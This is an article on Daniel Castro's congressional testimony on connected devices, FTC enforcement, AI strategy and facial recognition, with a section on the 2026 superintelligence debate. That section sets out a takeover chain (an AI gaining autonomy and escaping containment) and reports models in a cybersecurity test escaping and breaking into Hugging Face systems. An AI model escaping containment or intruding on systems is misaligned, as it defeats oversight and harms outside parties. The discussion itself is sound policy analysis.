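# Daniel Castro's testimony to Congress on AI, data and emerging technology

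## Daniel Castro, ITIF and the early hearings on connected devices and the FTC, 2014 to 2016

Daniel Castro is a technology policy analyst who has testified before US congressional committees on artificial intelligence, data privacy, facial recognition and internet governance. Since 4 May 2026 he has been president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes policies favouring technological innovation. In his testimony he has argued for harm-based regulation, under which the law would act on demonstrated injury from a use of data or technology rather than restrict data collection or the technology itself in advance.

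Castro came to policy from information security. *Daniel Castro*, his profile on the think tank's website, lists a master's degree in information security from Carnegie Mellon University and a period at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, where he audited security and management controls on federal computer systems. According to ITIF, he joined in 2007, a year after Robert Atkinson founded it, and later succeeded Atkinson as president. He also founded and directs ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, an institute for data and AI policy.

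ITIF describes itself as nonpartisan. Its publicly listed supporters have included large technology companies, and it has also received government money from the US Election Assistance Commission, which funded two projects on voting that Castro directed. The corporate support is relevant because many of the rules he has opposed would apply to such companies, though it does not settle whether his arguments are right.

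### How testimony works, and where Castro gave it

A committee's chair invites the witnesses to a hearing, but in practice the majority party's staff choose most of them and the minority party usually names at least one. Each witness submits written testimony, delivers a shorter version in about five minutes, and then takes questions. Members can send more questions afterwards; at Castro's 2015 hearing they had ten business days to do so.

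People who do not appear at a hearing can submit a statement for the record. In March 2016, Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, sent the House commerce subcommittee his views on wearable devices in *Statement for the Record* (2016). Committees print these statements alongside the testimony, but members have no chance to question the author.

Castro's main appearances were as follows.

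| Date | Body | Hearing or session | Castro's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | House Judiciary subcommittee | Should the Department of Commerce Relinquish Direct Oversight Over ICANN? (the body that manages internet domain names) | Senior analyst |
| March 2015 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | The Internet of Things: Exploring the Next Technology Frontier | Vice president |
| May 2016 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | Legislative Hearing on 17 FTC Bills | Vice president |
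| December 2017 | Senate Commerce subcommittee | Digital Decision-Making: The Building Blocks of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence | Vice president |
| January 2020 | House Oversight and Reform Committee | Facial Recognition Technology (Part III): Ensuring Commercial Transparency and Accuracy | Vice president |
| February 2022 | Committee on House Administration | Big Data: Privacy Risks and Needed Reforms in the Public and Private Sectors | Vice president |
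| November 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forum (a closed meeting, not a hearing) | Privacy and liability | Vice president |

### The Internet of Things, March 2015

The Internet of Things refers to ordinary objects, from thermostats to bridges, that have sensors and an internet connection. On 24 March 2015 the House Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade held a hearing on it, after a morning showcase where companies demonstrated their products to members. The committee's printed record, *The Internet of Things* (2016), lists four witnesses, none from a consumer or privacy group: Castro and executives from the chip maker Intel, the home electronics company Belkin and the alarm company LiveWatch.

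Castro's written testimony, *Congressional Testimony for “The Internet of Things”*, began with the benefits of connected devices. Pill bottles that remind patients to take a dose could reduce the $290 billion that missed medication costs the United States each year. A thermostat that learns a household's routine could cut its energy use by up to 20 percent. Connected factories could add $371 billion in value worldwide over four years. These are mostly estimates of what the devices might do. Castro also repeated a claim by Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, that public squeamishness about mining health data probably causes around 100,000 deaths a year. Castro offered no calculation for the number, and Google had an interest in the conclusion.

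Castro's argument about privacy starts from how people use data. He asked the subcommittee to imagine a pressure sensor in a home's plumbing. One service might use its readings to find leaks, and another to notice that an older person living alone has not run a tap all day. Nobody needs to have planned the second service when the sensor was installed. For Castro, much of the value of data comes from analyzing, sharing and combining it after collection.

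Castro therefore argued that data minimization is a mistake. Under this principle, an organisation should collect only the data it needs for a specific purpose. It is one of the Fair Information Practice Principles, a set of privacy rules from the 1970s. Castro objected that an organisation often cannot know in advance which data will prove useful. He also argued that privacy notices were often impractical, because many connected devices have no screen or never deal directly with the person whose data they gather, and a house full of devices could overwhelm its owner with disclosures.

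He proposed instead that Congress restrict uses of personal data that cause identifiable harm and leave collection alone. He had already told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, that policymakers should regulate the use of data rather than its collection (*Comments to the FTC on the Internet of Things*, 2014). When Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked him at the hearing what role Congress should play, he said, "Define harm and not regulate the collection."

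Castro's model was the law against pregnancy discrimination, which forbids an employer to reject a woman because she is pregnant. He said it makes no difference whether the employer learned of the pregnancy from a smart-home system, guessed it, or saw her walking down the street. He argued that once Congress bans a use of data, consumers are safe wherever their data goes, even after a breach.

The example works well for decisions made by law-abiding employers and insurers, but less well elsewhere. A rejected applicant seldom learns why, so a ban on the use may be hard to enforce once the employer has the information, and criminals will not obey it. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the full committee, had raised both kinds of worry in his opening statement. He described a bracelet that records his heart rate, sleep and movements, and warned that an employer might demand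 such data from job applicants, the manufacturer might sell it to an insurer, or a hacker might post it online and follow his location. Castro's rule addresses the employer and the insurer but does little about the hacker, who would have less to take if less data were stored.

Pallone was also concerned about physical danger. One hacker had shown that he could remotely make an insulin pump deliver a lethal overdose, and others had taken over a car's steering and brakes. Pallone wanted manufacturers to build security into their devices, and noted that an FTC witness had recommended a week earlier that Congress add device security to its data security bill. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how to keep sensitive information from people who weren't meant to see it and stop strangers from switching products off.

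Castro accepted that security mattered, but preferred incentives to mandates. His main request was a federal law requiring companies to tell consumers about data breaches. More than 5,000 breaches, affecting over 800 million records, had become public in the previous decade. Disclosure is expensive and embarrassing, so a duty to disclose gives companies a reason to prevent breaches. Some state laws strengthened that incentive by excusing companies from disclosure if the stolen data was securely encrypted.

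He wanted the federal law to replace the differing state laws so that companies could spend less on legal compliance and more on security. But nothing obliges companies to spend the savings on security, and consumers in states with strict laws could lose protection if Congress set a lower standard. The proposal is also slightly inconsistent with the rest of his case, because a duty to notify applies when data leaks, before anyone has shown that a consumer was harmed.

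Castro also asked for some government action, including a law to help organisations share information about cyber threats, security training in technical degrees, and a national strategy to speed up the adoption of connected devices. He wanted pilot projects for smart cities and a plan from the Department of Housing and Urban Development to promote smart homes.

*With the Internet of Things in Full Force, Will Congress Act*, published by IAPP, the trade association for privacy professionals, reported that the whole panel favoured a "light-touch" approach. The panellists agreed less on the details. Brian Van Harlingen of Belkin told Blackburn that companies should pay close attention to notice and choice for consumers, the system whose limits Castro had described. IAPP also noted that the FTC had said in January that legislation specific to connected devices would be premature, while recommending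 privacy and security practices to companies. Castro was therefore arguing against new restrictions that the main regulator was not yet requesting, although it did want broader data security legislation.

Castro's influence on what Congress did next is hard to find. Benton's *Industry Sells Congress on Internet of Things*, a news summary, reported that the Senate passed a bipartisan resolution on the day of the hearing. The resolution supported a national strategy, as Castro did, but it passed too soon for his testimony that day to have been the cause. Michael Burgess of Texas, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, said members would take up a breach notification bill the next day. No such bill became law in that Congress. In December 2015 Congress did pass a law on sharing cyber threat information, but many companies and officials had sought one for years.

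A little earlier, the U.S. Senate had printed a paper by Castro and his colleague Joshua New, "10 Policy Principles for Unlocking the Potential of the Internet of Things", dated December 2014, in a hearing record. The record is most likely that of the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing of 11 February 2015, for which Justin Brookman, a privacy advocate at the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote his *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2015). The paper appears after a witness's prepared statement, among articles about smart farming and irrigation. This placement suggests that a witness with an interest in agriculture attached it, and it does not show that any senator had adopted the principles.

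### Seventeen bills on the FTC, May 2016

Castro returned to the same subcommittee on 24 May 2016, this time to discuss the FTC, which would have to apply much of any harm-based regime. The hearing covered 17 bills. Republicans had written 11, including eight that would change the FTC's procedures, and Democrats had written the other six.

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. It is deceptive if it misleads consumers on a point that would affect their choices. In later comments on an FTC case, the International Center for Law and Economics pointed out that the agency's 1983 policy statement does not require it to prove injury in each deception case (ICLE 2017). Geoffrey Manne, the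 think tank's founder, had testified beside Castro.

According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's printed record, *Legislative Hearing on 17 FTC Bills* (2017), Castro said the FTC should take no enforcement action unless it could show substantial injury that was "more than trivial or merely speculative". He said it should concentrate on "direct and tangible consumer harm". He reasoned that if the agency punished a harmless mistake, companies would take it as a signal to spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on better products, including products that protect privacy.

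His example was Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers inside stores for retailers. Nomi's privacy policy said that shoppers could opt out at the stores, but they could not. Castro said that no law required Nomi to offer the choice and that the FTC had found nobody harmed by its absence. He thought the agency should have told Nomi about the error and checked that it was corrected. He warned that companies learn from such cases to promise nothing. Two FTC commissioners had dissented from the action against Nomi, including Joshua Wright, who had since left the agency and was also a witness on the panel.

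Suppose, in a variation on the Nomi case, that a tracking company promises an opt-out, fails to provide it, and records that a shopper spends time among the maternity clothes. If the company only keeps the record, the FTC could not act under Castro's proposed test, because the shopper has lost a choice but no money or job. If the company sells the record to an employer, who then turns her down for a job, the injury is direct and tangible enough to meet the test. Under existing law, the FTC could also act in the first case if the false promise was material, because a shopper may have entered the store relying on it.

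This position is stricter than the one Castro took in 2015. A ban on a harmful use, such as pregnancy discrimination, tells companies beforehand what they may not do. The 2016 test would also require the agency to show substantial injury before enforcing the general prohibition. The bans and the test can work together if Congress writes the bans. Where it has not, harmful uses would go unaddressed if the agency could not show substantial injury.

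David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, feared that tighter rules on unfairness would put cases like DesignerWare at risk. The company's software could secretly photograph people in their homes through rented computers, which was unscrupulous but did no economic harm. Castro could reply that secret photographs in a home are a substantial injury even if the victims lose no money, but he would then have to count more than lost money or a lost job as harm, which would make the Nomi case harder to dismiss.

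Edith Ramirez, who chaired the FTC, was more worried about harm that had not happened yet. She was responding to a bill by Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, that would write parts of the agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness into law. She recalled an old case in which Philip Morris had handed out free razor blades in a way that might let small children open the packages, and argued that the FTC should not have to wait for a child to be cut before acting. Ramirez said the bill's language about speculative harm could create doubt about such cases and lead to more litigation.

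Mullin answered that his bill did not change the agency's power over practices "likely to cause" injury. On that reading, the agency could still act in the razor blade case. Castro's wording was less clear. A serious risk to children is hardly "merely speculative", but ITIF's *Congress Should Modernize FTC to Enable Robust Innovation While Better Protecting Consumers* (2016), a press release on his testimony, proposed limiting enforcement to cases with "concrete consumer harm". The proposal's scope depends on whether a probable injury counts as concrete, which neither the release nor his opening statement resolved.

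His other example fits the test badly. In 2014 Apple settled an FTC complaint over purchases that children made on their parents' accounts. After a password was entered, further purchases could be made for 15 minutes without it, and Apple had not told customers this. The charges came to millions of dollars, which is clearly a tangible harm. Castro was in effect objecting that the benefits were larger, because most customers liked not having to retype a password, and people who must type one constantly may choose a weaker one. But the unfairness test already requires the FTC to weigh harm against benefits. Wright, an economist, made a better objection, saying that the FTC had assigned the design no benefits.

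### Consent orders, objections and the fate of the bills

Castro also cited Apple in a dispute over consent orders, the settlements in which a company agrees to stop a practice and accept supervision. FTC orders generally last 20 years. One of the bills would have cut most of them to eight years, and Castro called the 20-year term a waste of time and money for everyone. Vladeck challenged supporters of the bill to name a company whose innovation an order had held back; Google, Facebook and Twitter were all under orders and thriving. Castro pointed to Apple, where the government had in effect taken charge of a product's design. Ramirez had told members that companies did not need permission to launch new products. Wright replied that most did not, but that orders like Apple's could require permission for particular design changes.

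The FTC had its own evidence for long orders. In its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2016), the agency counted at least ten court actions over serious, recurring violations of orders more than 15 years old. One concerned a hearing-aid company that had been under an order since 1976 and faced new allegations of false claims in 1995. Under an eight-year limit, those orders would have expired before the violations came to court. But ten cases do not prove that every company needs 20 years of supervision, and the FTC acknowledged that it sometimes set shorter terms for particular provisions.

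Ramirez also resisted two transparency measures that Castro supported. He wanted the FTC to disclose when it decided not to pursue an investigation, so that companies could learn what was lawful. She said the agency had closed about 250 investigations in the past year, and that describing the facts could identify a company even without naming it. Castro also wanted the FTC to support every policy recommendation with a cost-benefit analysis. The agency had some 80 economists, and Ramirez said that doing a full analysis each time would severely limit the advice it could give to Congress and the states.

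Pallone saw the Republican procedural bills as disguised deregulation. He said Republicans had praised the FTC's expertise in privacy while proposing to take away its limited powers, and that Congress should be "giving the FTC additional tools, not raiding their toolshed". He also doubted that members could examine 17 bills properly in one hearing.

The subcommittee nevertheless sent the full committee a draft that combined several of the procedural changes. About thirty consumer and public interest groups objected in a joint letter, *Consumer Groups urge House to Support a Strong and Effective FTC*, published by the Center for Digital Democracy. They feared that the draft would weaken action against practices with no direct physical effect, such as harassing late-night telephone calls. Their objection about consent orders was more technical and probably stronger. In most cases the FTC can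 fine a company only for breaking an order, so once the order expires, the company can usually repeat the original offence without risking a fine.

Congress did not enact the combined bill, but in December 2016 it passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids contract terms that forbid customers to post honest negative reviews and lets the FTC act against companies that use them. The bill had sponsors in both parties. Castro and Ramirez had both supported giving the FTC that power and ending the exemption that kept telephone and broadband carriers largely beyond its reach. The power over review terms was the item on Castro's list that became law, while the limits he wanted on FTC enforcement did not pass.

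## The Senate hearing on artificial intelligence, December 2017

Castro's next main appearance was on 12 December 2017, before the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on communications, technology, innovation and the internet. In the House he had mostly urged regulators to show restraint. Here he also wanted the government to adopt an ambitious national strategy to bring AI into American industry before other countries brought it into theirs.

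*Digital Decision-Making* (2019), the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record of the hearing, contains statements from five witnesses. Castro testified alongside Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had recently been deputy US chief technology officer; Victoria Espinel, head of BSA, a trade group for software companies such as Apple and Microsoft; Dario Gil of IBM; and Cindy Bethel, a roboticist at Mississippi State University. No consumer or civil rights group testified, though the Electronic Privacy Information Center sent a letter.

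### The case for adoption

Castro said the main goal of AI policy should be to speed up the technology's development and use. He expected companies with AI to have an enormous advantage over those without it, so he wanted the country to concentrate on its traded sectors, the industries that face foreign competition. An American carmaker may lose sales if a Japanese carmaker automates its factories first, but a dentist in Ohio doesn't compete with dentists in Japan.

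Castro took his economic figures from consultancies. McKinsey had estimated that by 2025 the automation of knowledge work would be worth $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion worldwide. Accenture thought AI could add two percentage points to annual US growth by 2035, and Deloitte thought it could save the federal government up to $41.1 billion a year. All three firms sell advice on adopting technology, and the margins were wide. McKinsey's estimate for autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles ran from $0.2 trillion to $1.9 trillion. McKinsey was also estimating potential value, including consumer benefits that are not counted in GDP, but Castro wrote that AI "will generate" these sums.

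Castro's examples of what AI could already do were firmer. Stanford researchers had built software that analyzed lung biopsies faster and more accurately than a top pathologist. Other programs wrote newspaper reports on Little League games, which nobody would have paid a journalist to cover.

Castro then compared the United States with its competitors. Canada had launched a strategy in March 2017 to train more AI researchers and set up three research centres. Japan had published a roadmap in May focused on productivity, mobility and health. China had issued a plan in July to equal the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's "premier artificial intelligence innovation center" by 2030. The US government had spent about $1.1 billion on AI research in 2015, but Castro said it had neither declared an intention to lead nor worked out how to do so.

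He warned that China had already overtaken the United States in published and cited papers on deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress in AI. But his argument was about adoption, and a country can publish fewer papers and still have more companies using AI. Castro gave no figures on how many American or Chinese companies used AI, and he recommended that the government start collecting them.

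His colleague Joshua New, in *Congressional Testimony for “Digital Decision-Making”*, printed the proposed strategy as a list of five parts:

- more federal money for AI research that industry is unlikely to fund, and better coordination between agencies
- education, retraining and diversity programmes, along with immigration rules that let companies hire skilled computer scientists
- reviews by federal and state regulators to find rules that obstruct commercial uses of AI in fields such as transport, health care and finance
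- more government datasets for developers, and help for companies that want to share data, as the Department of Transportation was doing with the safety of autonomous vehicles
- statistics on how far businesses have adopted AI, like those the government once kept on rural electrification

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked where the government should use AI. Castro said agencies were not measuring what they did with it, and that a team manager who wanted something as simple as automated calendaring had no good place to go for help. He suggested that senators call in the agencies' chief information officers, and that each agency pick its three best opportunities and pursue them over the next 12 months.

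Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had opened with the stricter condition that the government should not buy or use an AI system if it cannot explain what the system does. His rule could exclude effective systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, but Castro's plan had no comparable safeguard for people affected by government decisions.

### Bias and explanations

Castro contrasted two principles of oversight. The precautionary principle, as he described it, requires a technology to be proven safe before anyone may use it. Under the innovation principle, which he preferred, policymakers deal with risks as they arise or leave them to the market. He wanted rules for particular sectors rather than a general AI law, and he repeated his view from the FTC hearing that regulators should pursue tangible harm and leave harmless missteps alone.

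He expected the market to correct much of the bias in AI. He argued that if some lenders' algorithms kept rejecting minority applicants with good credit, competitors would have a reason to win those customers.

This works only if the competitors can see the mistake. In his written testimony, *Digital Decision-Making*, Felten (2017) explained why they might not. A system that learns from biased past decisions is likely to repeat them, and one that learns mostly from one group may serve other groups badly. Even with ideal data, statistical effects can favour larger groups. Suppose five banks train their software on similar records of past loans. All five may reject the same reliable borrower, and none will find out that she would have repaid. Felten thought better data and algorithms could reduce the problem, and supported more research on both.

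Schatz raised the case of predictive policing, where there is no market because residents cannot switch to a competing police department. A department sends officers where its software predicts crime, the officers find more crime there, and the new arrests go back into the data. Schatz told Castro that he did not think the goal was to "race as fast as we can in all sectors without regard to consequences".

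In a written question, Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, cited a study in which job applicants with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. Udall described it as a study of AI, but the figure most likely comes from a 2004 experiment in which human employers read the résumés. Castro's answer was more careful than his testimony. He wrote that regulators would need to keep intervening against discrimination, but that existing law already covered it because an employer cannot escape the Civil Rights Act by using an algorithm. He suggested that companies test their systems for unequal effects on different groups, and that Congress consider banning employment discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity.

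Castro criticized the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was to take effect in May 2018. He said it would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions and to human review. When Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican chairman, asked which foreign mistakes to avoid, Castro described an online lender run entirely by AI. If every rejected applicant could appeal to a person, he said, the lender would need staff to hear the appeals, and its business model would fail. Human review would add to the lender's costs, but applicants also have an interest in correcting errors. Legal scholars disagreed about whether the regulation created a full right to explanation.

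The other witnesses took positions in between. Espinel opposed any rule that would force companies to hand over source code or algorithms, but accepted that they would have to give people meaningful information about how their systems operate. Gil said a doctor might need to justify a diagnosis that AI had suggested. Felten thought disclosure was useful but limited, because even the designers of a system may struggle to understand it. He proposed that developers state which safety and fairness properties a system has, and under what conditions, then support those claims with design reviews, laboratory tests and monitoring.

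Castro came close to this when he told Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, that regulators should measure outcomes and ask whether they were fair. He summed up his preference as "fewer cops and more sandboxes". A sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. Felten's approach would be more demanding for developers, who would have to produce evidence of safety rather than wait for harm to appear. But Felten also told the subcommittee that AI needed no special regulations. Espinel agreed with Castro about research, skills and data, so the panel gave senators little reason to think a general AI law was urgent.

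### Jobs and safety

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked which predictions about jobs were exaggerated. Castro named a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who had estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. He objected that their list of high-risk jobs included barbers and fashion models, and that they ignored the new jobs that appear when higher productivity cuts prices or raises wages. He also said the study was not peer reviewed. That was out of date, because the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* had published it in January 2017.

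Castro cited an ITIF study that found less change in the mix of American occupations than at any time in 165 years. But past changes are weak evidence of how a technology that most companies had yet to adopt would affect jobs. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, saw the finding as a bad sign, because an economy with less turnover may also have slower wage growth and more inequality. Castro had given Amazon as an example of a fast-growing company that used AI heavily, and Peters replied that this was great for Amazon but less so for the shops it was putting out of business.

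Castro expected some workers to lose their jobs. He supported retraining, a strong safety net and reform of unemployment insurance, and in a written answer to Peters he also supported a tax credit for companies that train their staff.

Safety received less attention. Castro distinguished narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from artificial general intelligence, which could match people at any task. He wrote that for the foreseeable future general AI would exist in Hollywood scripts, not in Silicon Valley's laboratories. Felten saw no clear technical path to general AI and advised policymakers to concentrate on narrow AI for at least the next decade, but he told senators they could not rule out general AI.

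Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked in writing whether some tasks were too sensitive for algorithms. Castro answered that oversight should match the risk and differ by industry. He added that AI mistakes are a problem only if they go undetected, which is true of a misfiled document but not of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian.

### What Congress did next

Cantwell introduced the FUTURE of AI Act on the day of the hearing, with Young and Edward Markey of Massachusetts. The bill, which did not pass, would have created a federal committee to advise on AI. Espinel praised it at the hearing. ITIF welcomed it within hours, and Castro said it would put the country "on the right track to developing an effective strategy". The sponsors had written the bill before Castro testified, so his testimony cannot have prompted it.

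Congress later adopted much of what he had recommended. In 2018 it created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The AI in Government Act, which Schatz had sponsored, became law in December 2020 and set up a centre to help federal agencies adopt AI. The National AI Initiative Act, in force since January 2021, coordinated federal research and created an advisory committee much like the one in Cantwell's bill. These measures are consistent with Castro's testimony, but also with that of Felten, who had asked for more research money, expertise and coordination across government.

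The hearing record is better evidence of who used Castro's testimony. Schatz, Peters and Udall each challenged specific claims he made. Young cited studies projecting that AI would raise US growth from 2.6 to 4.6 percent by 2035. Castro had quoted the same two-point gain from Accenture, but Young did not credit him and could have taken it from Accenture's public report.

The OPEN Government Data Act is more closely connected to Castro's work. It became law in January 2019 as part of a larger act on evidence in policymaking, and it requires agencies to publish non-sensitive data in formats that computers can read. ITIF says Castro played a key role in it. He and New had published a legislative agenda on data in 2015, so his involvement may go back well before the hearing. At the hearing, he asked for more government datasets but did not name the bill. Espinel, another witness, urged senators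 to pass the bill, which the House had already passed, and thanked Schatz, its original sponsor in the Senate.

### Castro's position in 2026

Castro kept to the innovation principle after 2017. In a report summarised by ITIF (2019), he and a co-author criticised policies "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios". By December 2025 he was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), which summarises his article in The Dispatch, opposes a ban but supports incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems.

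In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Castro called the ban a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness*, 2026).

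Castro answered more fully on 16 September in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, had put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 percent. Castro replied that nobody has an empirical basis for such a number. He accepted that fraud, cyberattacks and unexpected behaviour by AI agents call for serious investment in testing, monitoring and accountability. He also wanted research on containing AI systems and on alignment, which means making them pursue the goals people intend.

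But he opposed slowing AI development. He argued that more capable systems could help researchers find security flaws and test safeguards, so slowing AI might also delay the tools for controlling it. He had made a similar argument about hacking in May, when ITIF (2026) quoted him as saying that the only solution was for American companies to use AI for cyber-defence.

In November, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, he described two possible alliances. One joins progressives such as Sanders with populist conservatives, and would probably favour pauses in AI development and moratoriums on data centres. The other, which he supports, would pay for safety research, back CAISSI, a federal centre for superintelligence standards, and speed up the use of AI in health care, education and transport.

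Castro's goal of rapid adoption has hardly changed since 2017. In *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, he still describes the task as maximizing AI's benefits while managing its risks. His view of which risks deserve public money has changed. In 2017 he dismissed general AI as Hollywood fiction, but he now supports a government centre whose name includes "superintelligence". He also used to argue that American leadership would help keep AI safe because American companies were at the forefront of building it responsibly. His September essay acknowledges that several of those companies' leaders now favour a slower pace, and he disagrees with them.

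### The case for binding limits

Supporters of binding limits can accept all the testing Castro wants and still ask what happens when a model fails, because funding tests can help identify a dangerous model but does not by itself stop a company from releasing it. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether the most advanced models are safe to release. He concedes that catastrophic harm is still theoretical but says the capabilities that could cause it, especially in hacking, are not.

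Under the innovation principle, governments should address risks as they arise, which assumes they will be able to act then. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that building the capacity to govern transformative AI takes years, so it must begin before the technology exists. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the danger from AI that automates AI research is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. But urgency does not require a ban. Castro could accept much of what Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality*. They would avoid overregulation for now while strengthening the government's ability to respond, and they say that some safety measures barely affect innovation.

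His competitive argument also has critics. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries become less secure when they drop safeguards for fear of a rival's dominance. This is a good argument against abolishing oversight to beat China, but a weaker one against Castro's objection to a pause, since a pause in one country does not bind the others.

The hardest problem for Castro is that harm-based regulation acts only after an injury, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it or act. Even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Castro could answer that the 1 percent is as much a guess as Hubinger's 10 percent, and that delaying AI would also lead to deaths if AI speeds up medicine. Both points are fair, but a lack of data is not evidence that the risk is small.

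Castro also tries to show this by listing five steps that would have to happen. An AI system must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and overcome whatever obstacles remain. Requiring more steps does make an outcome less likely, but how much less depends on the probability of each step, which no one has measured. If each step had a 63 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the total would be about 10 percent, close to Hubinger's figure. At 10 percent each, it would be one in 100,000.

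He also compares the warnings to the old fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists had a strong answer because cosmic rays had been striking the planet at higher energies for billions of years without harm. There is no similar safety record for AI systems more capable than people.

Castro's claim that researchers have shown pieces of the chain only in controlled settings is also out of date. In July 2026, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident does not show that the models wanted to hurt anyone, and it does not support a figure of 10 percent. But the containment failed, and an outside company suffered a concrete injury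 even by the standard Castro proposed for the FTC.

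## The House hearing on commercial facial recognition, January 2020

In 2017 Castro had argued in general terms that competition and existing law would correct biased algorithms. On 15 January 2020 he defended a similar view of facial recognition before the House Oversight and Reform Committee, which had a month-old government study of the technology's errors. The committee had held two hearings on the subject in 2019. Its chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, opened the third by saying that the technology was "just not ready for primetime".

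*Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's printed transcript, lists four witnesses besides Castro: Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University; Brenda Leong of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit; Charles Romine, who ran the laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests facial recognition software; and Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, whose members sell it. In 2019 ITIF had joined technology and law enforcement groups in a letter asking Congress not to ban police use of facial recognition. At the hearing, Castro also opposed bans on commercial use.

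### Three technologies and two kinds of error

In his written testimony, *Testimony of Daniel Castro* (2020), Castro distinguished three technologies that news reports often confuse. Facial detection finds a face in an image, as a camera does before it focuses. Facial analysis estimates traits such as age, gender or mood. A shop might use it to count customers who are women over 50. Facial recognition compares faces by turning each one into a set of numbers and scoring how similar two sets are.

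Facial recognition can be one-to-one, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner, or one-to-many, as when police compare a suspect's photo with a database of mugshots to identify the suspect.

Both kinds of facial recognition can produce a false positive, which matches two different people, or a false negative, which fails to match two photos of the same person. A phone owner who gets a false negative has to type a passcode, while a false positive in a police search can send officers to the wrong house. The operator chooses a confidence threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Raising it reduces false positives but increases false negatives. NIST points out that a system normally applies one threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust to the person in the photo. One group may therefore have more false matches than another.

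### The evidence on bias

Castro said that many claims of racial bias relied on an MIT Media Lab study that had tested facial analysis, not recognition. He was right, because the researchers had tested software that guesses a person's gender. Two of the algorithms guessed wrong for almost 35 percent of Black women. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the NIST study before the committee, made the same correction but also called the MIT work a "cautionary tale", because it showed that demographic group can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces.

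Facial analysis can also be harmful. Deb Haaland, a New Mexico Democrat, raised the case of HireVue, a company whose software scored job applicants partly on their facial movements. Whittaker replied that such software can favour people who resemble those a company has already hired, and that no scientific consensus supported the method.

Castro relied on NIST for his claims about recognition itself, telling the committee that the most accurate algorithms NIST had evaluated "show little to no bias". Grother and colleagues had run 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Some of the one-to-many algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives across demographic groups. Romine confirmed that these included some of the most accurate algorithms.

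Most algorithms did worse. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. On immigration application photos, false positives were most common for people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. On American mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. In one-to-one tests, women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

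Castro's other quotation from the study was misleading. He wrote that the best one-to-one algorithms had error rates below 1 percent "for almost all countries and demographic groups". In the study, that phrase refers only to false negatives, and the large differences between groups were in false positives.

In one of the study's examples, Grother and colleagues used an algorithm called imperial-002 to compare pairs of different people of the same sex and country of birth. It wrongly matched about one in 22,000 Polish pairs and one in 400 Vietnamese pairs, roughly a fiftyfold difference. Twelve days after the hearing, ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by Castro and his colleague Michael McLaughlin, listed imperial-002 among the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms.

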